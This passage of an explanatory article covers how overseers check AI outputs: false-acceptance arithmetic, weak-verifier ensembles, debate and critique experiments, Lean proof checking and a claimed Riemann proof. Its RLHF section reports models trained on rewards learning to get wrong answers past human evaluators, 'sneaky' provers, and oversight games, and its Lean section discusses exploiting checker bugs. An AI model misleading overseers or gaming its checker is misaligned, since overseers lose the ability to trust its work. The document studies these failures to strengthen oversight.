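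The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Many of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and his co-authors speculate that weaker models write fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but the formula gives the same pattern even if the tests miss an equal share of every model's wrong programs, because weaker models have a lower p.

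Results get worse with more attempts when the tasks vary in difficulty. In a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of the tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt succeeds with probability 87% on an easy task and 13% on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. An accepted program is therefore correct about 96% of the time on an easy task, but only about 37% of the time on a hard one.

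| Attempt on which the tests first accept a program | Chance that the program is right |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 58% |
| Third | 42% |

Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so the tasks that need more attempts are mainly hard ones. Without tests, a single attempt is right 56% of the time. With the tests and unlimited attempts, accuracy rises to 72%, and more computing power cannot raise it further.

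If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the overseer in this example should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to yield an accepted wrong program than a right one. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts from the models' actual programs. When the harm was four times as large as the benefit, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm is large enough, the best number is zero.

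These models are small and the tasks easy by 2026 standards, and a stronger planner would have a higher accuracy ceiling. But a ceiling exists whenever the planner sometimes errs and the checker accepts some of the errors. It is easy to overlook because if the researchers had scored the programs with the same tests that selected them, every accepted program would have counted as right.

### Picking the best of many answers

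Instead of accepting the first answer that passes, an overseer can collect many answers and pick the one that looks best. This can fail in two ways: the planner may never produce a right answer, or the overseer may fail to recognize one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, separate the two by calculating

generation-verification gap = share of problems with at least one right answer among K attempts − share of problems for which the checker picks a right answer.

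A perfect checker picks a right answer whenever the model has generated one. A system called Weaver tries to get closer to this by combining 33 weak checkers. Some are language models that judge each answer, and others are reward models, which are trained to score answers. The best of these checkers picked a right answer up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst, so Weaver gives the more accurate ones more weight.

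To do this, it has to estimate how accurate each checker is, mostly without knowing the right answers, so it uses how often the checkers agree. Suppose half the answers are right, and three checkers that are better than chance make mistakes independently and equally often on right and wrong answers. If each pair agrees 68% of the time, each checker must be right 80% of the time. Two such checkers are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. Checkers that guessed at random would agree only half the time.

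For the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy | Points below a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 23.5 |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 19.7 |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% | 0 |

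Averaging the scores of ten good reward models barely improved on taking the first answer. Weaver closed most of the gap, although some of its checkers were as large as the model they checked. When the planner and all the checkers had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer.

The improvement depends on the checkers making different mistakes. With the earlier checker (t = 90%, f = 2%) and the planner that is right 1% of the time, 31% of accepted answers are right. Requiring a second, independent checker with the same error rates to accept as well raises that share to 95%, but a second checker that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first leaves it at 31%. Checkers that share mistakes also agree often, so a method that infers accuracy from agreement can overrate them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added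 checker helped less than the one before, because the checkers tended to share biases on hard questions.

Weaver also had trouble with AIMO 2024, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, because few of the answers were right. Since it always picks an answer, it returns a wrong one whenever all 100 attempts are wrong. An overseer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one still needs a threshold for rejecting the best candidate, and the acceptance formula applies to the candidates that pass.

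### Training a planner against its checker

So far, the planner's answers have not depended on the checker. But developers often use a checker's verdicts to train the planner, and this training can raise the acceptance rate either by making the planner right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Suppose a planner is right half the time, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The checker accepts 55% of all answers, and 82% of those are right. Then suppose training doubles the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, to 40%, and changes nothing else. Only 69% of accepted answers are now right, but the overall acceptance rate rises to 65%, which could be mistaken for progress.

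The most common method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and developers train the original model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect.

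In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

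| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. After the models were trained on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of their answers to reading questions, which is worse than random guessing.

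Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers as the original model's. They used the full three minutes on reading questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

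The researchers trained the programming model without human ratings. They had noticed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A model can therefore learn to get past human evaluators by training against a simple imitation of their checks.

To test whether the flawed reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and the false-accept rate rose much less. This suggests that the earlier models had been exploiting weaknesses in the checker. But the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and evaluators under time pressure, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models or to experts with much more time.

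Later work is consistent with this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a test about marketplaces, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The paper does not measure how often such language leads anyone to accept a wrong answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when flaws in preference data lead models to agree uncritically with users.

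### Training for answers that people can check

Training can also make a planner's answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

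The team then trained a prover together with a much smaller verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that do.
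3. Solutions from the newly trained prover, right and wrong in equal numbers, go into the verifier's training material for the next round.

Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were right. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

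The verifier also became harder to fool, which the team tested by training separate attackers to exploit it. After the initial round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training computation. When it had a thousandth, some attackers still succeeded until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were hard for people to read.

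This method also produces a model skilled at writing subtly wrong solutions. People judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately as the rounds went on, although this result comes from a pilot study that the team describes as potentially flawed.

A reward for the final answer alone gives a model no reason to explain itself well. This could explain why training on correct answers limited false acceptances in Wen and colleagues' study but made solutions unreadable in Kirchner and colleagues'. On the reading questions, Wen and colleagues found that models trained this way gave unconvincing explanations, which left evaluators unsure. Such explanations make an overseer less likely to accept wrong answers, but they don't help the overseer recognize right ones.

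Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this by training a translator to turn a fixed solver's answers into a form that is easier to check. The solver doesn't change, so it stays as accurate. The paper reports more legible solutions but leaves controlled tests with people to future work.

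Both methods need problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary RLHF does. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but another pilot study found no significant improvement in people's accuracy.

### Debate, consultancy and critiques

Another option is to help the checker while it decides. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot to consult on difficult questions. People with the chatbot answered substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it.

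Most later experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can question the AI.

Early results with people as debaters were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading arguments for both sides didn't help people answer hard reading questions under time pressure. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had experts debate about a passage that they had read but the judges hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy.

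Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Again, only the debaters could read the passage. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimized the debaters to be persuasive. Wen and colleagues found the opposite with a single model, which had no opponent to expose its false claims.

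In these reading experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge because they could see the text. They could quote it, and the judge could trust the quotations. A planner's advantage over its overseer is more often greater ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and used weaker models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate helped on the reading questions, but results were mixed where the debaters had no extra information.

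In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model, and rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Oversight succeeded less often as the gap in general ability widened. At a gap of 400 points, which in ordinary Elo means odds of ten to one, it succeeded in 51.7% of debates, 13.5% of games of Mafia (in which players try to identify a hidden traitor), 10.0% of attempts to find a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4% of war games.

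The stronger models in these games played to win, so the figures don't describe a planner that makes honest mistakes. Engels and colleagues also analysed a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Smaller steps make each stage safer but add stages at which oversight can fail, so they calculated how many steps give the best chance of success.

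Written critiques are a simpler kind of help. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs in code. It found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the code, and on naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with the model reported fewer of these than the model alone and found about as many real bugs.

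More recent results with people are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple ways of helping evaluators who knew that the model was usually right, and found no overall advantage, though showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. The paper also reanalysed data from an earlier, more optimistic study and concluded that the participants had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

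A method can therefore make a judge more accurate than an unaided one and still not be useful. An overseer who is 88% accurate with the help of debate would still do worse than one who accepts every answer from a planner that is right 95% of the time. The method is useful only if it leads the overseer to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

### When nobody knows the answers

All these researchers could count false acceptances only because they already knew the right answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people struggle to judge performance on the tasks that need such oversight, so it is hard to confirm that a method works on those tasks.

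The acceptance formula and the limit on repeated attempts still hold when the answers are unknown, because they follow from arithmetic. But the overseer needs values for p and f, and values measured on easier tasks may be wrong, because p usually falls on harder tasks and f may rise as errors become harder to notice.

An overseer could plant errors and count how many the checker finds. This measures the false-accept rate for planted errors, which may not resemble the planner's own. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognizing flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on errors that emerged from ordinary RLHF.

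Very low error rates also take many examples to establish. If a planner is right 1% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers, the checker must accept less than about 0.05% of the wrong ones for 95% of accepted answers to be right. To be 95% confident that the checker meets this limit, the overseer would have to see it reject about 6,300 answers known to be wrong without a mistake. The result would apply only to wrong answers of the same kind, and would not cover those from a planner that had since trained against the checker.

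Few of these experiments concern optimality, but the formula can be adapted to it. Suppose a critic searches for a lower-cost plan, and the overseer accepts the planner's plan as optimal if the critic finds none. The overseer can check the cost of any plan exactly, so it never rejects an optimal plan, and t is 100%. The false-accept rate is the share of suboptimal plans for which the critic fails to find a lower-cost alternative.

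In the previous section's main block-stacking test, about 36% of Gemini 3 Pro's valid plans were optimal. If a critic found a better plan for 90% of the others and the overseer rejected those, 85% of the remaining plans would be optimal. But the overseer can measure the critic's detection rate only on problems with a known optimum, and the critic may miss a far larger share of suboptimal plans on problems that nobody has solved.

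## Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, but even careful readers can miss mistakes. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*, twelve referees spent four years checking it and said they were 99% sure. Hales wanted to remove the remaining doubt, so he led a project to rewrite the proof in a language a computer could check. The project ran from 2003 to 2014, and The Indian Express reports that it took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

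AI has made this kind of translation much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic says the translation contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. The same checking method works for new proofs, including ones that no person has read.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. All the recent results in this section use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013.

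Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines "even": a number a is even if there is a whole number k with a = 2k. The statement is then:

> For all whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even.

The proof is a small program called a proof term. It takes two numbers m and n, with evidence that a = 2m and b = 2n, and returns the number m + n, with a calculation showing that a + b = 2(m + n). A part of Lean called the kernel confirms that the program would return what the statement requires for every possible input. If the program returned m + n + 1 instead, the kernel would reject the proof because 2m + 2n does not equal 2(m + n + 1).

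Lean checks a proof by type checking, the same test that stops a function from returning a word where the program needs a date. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. Logicians call this link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

People write long proofs as commands, such as "simplify this equation", which a large program called the elaborator turns into a proof term. The elaborator can contain bugs without making Lean unsound, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. For the same reason, the overseer doesn't have to trust the proof's author, whether that is a professor or a language model, and only needs the checker to be right, as with a solver's certificate.

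### What an overseer still has to trust

The kernel checks the statement as written, which may differ from what the author meant. Suppose someone had defined "a is even" to mean that there is a k with a = k. Every number would then be even, and the kernel would still accept the theorem about sums.

A proof also depends on axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept. Authors can add their own, including the theorem itself. They can also leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which Lean records as an extra axiom. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so an overseer can find gaps without reading the proof.

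A bug in the kernel is more dangerous than a bug elsewhere, because one false theorem is enough to prove anything. If the kernel accepted a proof that 0 = 1, for example, every number x would equal 0, because x = x × 1 = x × 0 = 0.

Compiling a Lean file runs code that the file's author wrote, and malicious code could tamper with the kernel while both are running. The recommended precaution is to export the proof terms to a plain data file and check that file separately. A tool called comparator does this and also confirms that the theorem matches a statement the overseer already trusts.

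### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, a false proof got past these precautions. The Collatz conjecture says that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. From 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no gaps. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

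The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the fix, adds that comparator offered no protection. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, didn't have this bug, but an older version had an unrelated one that its developers had only just fixed. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. An overseer who ran Lean's kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda would have seen both accept an invalid proof.

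The usual argument for using several checkers is, as Hindustan Times puts it, that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a good argument when faulty proofs are accidental. If each of two checkers had a one in a million chance of accepting a faulty proof, and the chances were independent, both would accept it one time in a trillion. But someone who knows a bug in each can write a proof that triggers both every time, so this calculation is of little use to an overseer when the author is looking for bugs.

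A language model that is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts could learn to exploit bugs in the checker. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, discusses this worry in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to, and he dismisses some reports to the contrary as publicity stunts.

AI models have become good at finding such bugs. Three days before Kumar's disproof, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only malicious code running alongside the kernel could exploit it, so people who used comparator were safe. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including those two. Two of the five could get past comparator. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more, which testers had found by having AI systems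 attack the kernel. I don't think the rising count is a sign that Lean was getting worse, since people were searching much harder.

### Checkers that come with a proof

The Lean developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers, and a public comparison site now lists 36. But Breitner argues that the real fix is a verified checker, one with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That formal proof would rule out programming bugs like the one Kumar exploited. It would also show that the rules of Lean's logic are consistent, which adding more ordinary checkers cannot do because they all share those rules.

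Mario Carneiro had been working for years on verifying the lean4lean checker, but its theory was unfinished in the summer of 2026. On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to try a different approach, a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Every Lean expression would stand for a set, and whenever the checker determined that an expression had a certain type, it would also prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set. This approach would have certified each run without proving anything about the program as a whole. The checker worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but was too slow for practical use.

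Breitner's later checker, con-leche, is verified as a program, so its guarantee covers every proof it might receive. The guarantee holds if set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

An overseer who uses con-leche still has to trust that its correctness theorem is stated correctly and that whatever checked the theorem worked properly. Con-leche is also built with Lean, so it relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs when it runs. The proofs don't cover the runtime, and a tester has already found a memory bug in it.

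### The Riemann Hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. It equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would mean that the prime numbers are distributed roughly as evenly as they could be.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and the proof, written entirely in Lean. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* puts the proof at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Serious work had begun on October 6, and the breakthrough came on November 15. A day later, the proof also covered a generalized hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function.

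Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the claimed proof adapts Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. The mathematician, Alpöge, says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He published no readable version of the proof. He also warned that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

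That admission would have been almost enough to dismiss any earlier claim. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Suppose one claim in a thousand is right. By the formula from the previous section, if a checker accepts every right proof and 1% of wrong ones, a claim it accepts has only a 9% chance of being right. Raising that chance to 99% would require a false-accept rate of about one in 100,000.

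### The four criteria

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that someone says Lean has checked. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered yes to all four.

1. **Is the statement correct?** The theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib and that specialists had vetted, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had any say in its wording.
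2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the same.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel, con-leche, a second verified checker called con-ron and several others all accepted the exported proof. The export contains no code that could interfere with them.

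The definition is short enough to read in full:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, ..., and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The definition includes the condition s ≠ 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1. Functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value there.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the most detailed record of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table shows its results as they stood late on the day of the announcement.

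| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors | finished at 16:43 UTC |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | only Lean's three standard axioms | not stated |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | no rejections | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| Nanoda on the full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Con-leche on the full export | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
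| Lean4lean on every compiled file | accepted | finished about 21:55 UTC |

Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. This would detect whether someone had altered a definition in those files, which could change the theorem's meaning without changing its wording.

Some runs didn't succeed at first. Five files hit lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict on the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so he had to use a newer con-leche. These checkers were incomplete, which delayed the work but gave no reason to doubt the proof.

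The search took about 41 days, about 18,000 times as long as con-leche's run and 2,100 times as long as nanoda's. These ratios compare elapsed time, not the amount of computation. Still, anyone with a large server can repeat the check without knowing number theory, using about 50 gigabytes of memory. The exported proof is 62 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of the size of the Pythagorean triples proof.

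Understanding AI writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. The Collatz episode shows that this can happen with two checkers when someone designs a proof to exploit both. This proof would have to exploit an unknown bug in every checker that accepted it, including one with a proof of its own correctness. The evidence supports Sutherland's estimate, quoted in Xataka, that the chance of something being wrong is "approximately zero".

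### Correct but not yet understood

Even so, nobody can yet explain the whole proof. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a mathematician who has worked through a paper line by line should know why the result is true. Mathematicians still have to do that work after a successful Lean check. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explaining the methods.

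Buzzard had made a similar point about Fermat's Last Theorem, which he had a five-year grant to formalize when Anthropic's version appeared. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled and checked the code himself and thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, asked The Indian Express whether a theorem that nobody can understand counts as proven. The answer depends on what people want from a proof. To use a theorem, they only need it to be true. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and programmers can now rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis holds. But mathematicians who hoped the proof would contain ideas for solving other problems need to understand it.

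On the same day as Alpöge, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI. Masullo can answer questions about the draft, which has not been formally checked. Alpöge's code has passed every check, but no author can explain all of it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to any of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a correct solution must also appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must broadly accept it before a committee considers an award. The only prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, took from 2002 to 2010.

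The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On December 4, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". But it said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous, and that the institute's principles concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the prize.

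### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most AI mathematics doesn't come with a complete formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one of its models, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three the next day. The Indian Express reports that one contained a sign error, which invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Of the remaining 719 main results, OpenAI's repository lists 300, or about 42%, as formalized in Lean.

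Overseers have to check the other 419 manuscripts by reading them. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since it isn't clear how many of the manuscripts anyone had checked carefully by then. The withdrawals show how one mistake can spread when papers build on each other. Lean makes such dependence visible, because it lists any unproved result a theorem uses, or a "sorry", among that theorem's axioms.

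Sundararajan objects that releasing so many unverified proofs leaves other researchers to check them without pay, although the proofs may not be meant for people to read. Referees spent four years checking one of Hales's proofs and still couldn't certify it.

The 300 formalized results also need some human checking. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was unusually easy to check because its one-line definition was already in a public library. A new research result often involves new concepts, which someone has to define in Lean before stating the theorem. An overseer then has to read those definitions and confirm that they match the manuscript.

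### Theorems that state the wrong problem

Errors in formal statements are common. miniF2F is a set of 488 competition problems that researchers have long used to test AI provers. A 2025 review, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the formal and English versions of more than half of them. Many were probably minor, but an omitted condition can make a hard problem trivial or impossible.

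AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős have run into this difficulty. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, problem 124 from a public list of Erdős's problems. For a set of numbers such as 3, 4 and 7, the problem is to determine whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. Aristotle returned a proof that Lean accepted, and early announcements presented it as solving a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years.

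But the formal statement counted 1 as a power of each number, since 3⁰ = 1. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question that excludes 1, and the new proof didn't answer it. Erdős's later wording is ambiguous, so he may have asked the easier version too. Lean had verified that the theorem followed from the axioms, but people still had to work out which problem it solved.

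Sometimes the original problem is badly stated. The published wording of problem 728 allowed trivial solutions, so users of the list had to reconstruct what Erdős and his co-authors had probably meant before a proof would be useful. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved the reconstructed version in January 2026.

The mismatch between the Lean code and the paper for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is less serious, because the Lean code still proves the theorem if its formal statement is right.

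An overseer can test a formal statement by deriving known consequences from it. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also examined whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Such a derivation should fail if the formal statement is accidentally too weak. The overseer doesn't need to understand the 17 million lines, but the test does require someone who knows what the hypothesis should imply.

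## Software, algorithms and open-ended work

Lean can fully check a proof once the theorem is stated correctly. AI systems also produce algorithms, programs and research plans, and for most of this work an exact check covers only part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, run far slower than it could, or be too messy to maintain.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

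AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs by a process resembling natural selection. It keeps a population of programs, has language models rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the new versions with an evaluator that the user typically provides (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 by 4 matrix as a 2 by 2 matrix of blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve made 15 rounds of changes to a search program, and that program found the new method.

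Anyone can check the result with algebra. In Strassen's method for 2 by 2 matrices, for example, the top right entry of the product should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The method gets it by adding two of its seven products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, so this entry is right for every pair of matrices. In the 4 by 4 case, each of the 16 entries of the answer could involve any entry of the first matrix times any entry of the second. That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, each of which must be exactly 0 or 1. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second. Unlike Freivalds' test, this check covers all possible matrices and has no chance of error.

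Other researchers could build on the method without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) uses a change of variables to turn it into a version with only rational coefficients, still with 48 multiplications. This version works in any number system that allows division by 2. The paper also mentions that someone had announced a similar result earlier, which an algebraic proof that the method works would not reveal.

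### Whether 48 is the minimum

Nobody has proved that 48 multiplications are necessary. Chengu Wang (2026), in *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields*, quotes a general lower bound by Markus Bläser. For multiplying an n by m matrix by an m by n matrix, with m at least n and n at least 3, it is

2mn + 2n − m − 2.

With n and m both equal to 4, this gives 34, so the minimum could be anywhere from 34 to 48. The minimum may also depend on the number system. In 2022, an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaTensor, found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

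Researchers have settled a few smaller cases, including 2 by 2 matrices, for which the minimum is seven multiplications. Wang uses this case to explain how his program finds lower bounds. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the first product in any correct method multiplies some combination of entries from the first matrix, such as a₁₁ + a₂₂, by something else. For matrices where that combination is 0, the first product is also 0, so the remaining products must give the right answer without it. Wang's program shows that these matrices need at least six products, whichever combination the method starts with, so the full method needs at least seven.

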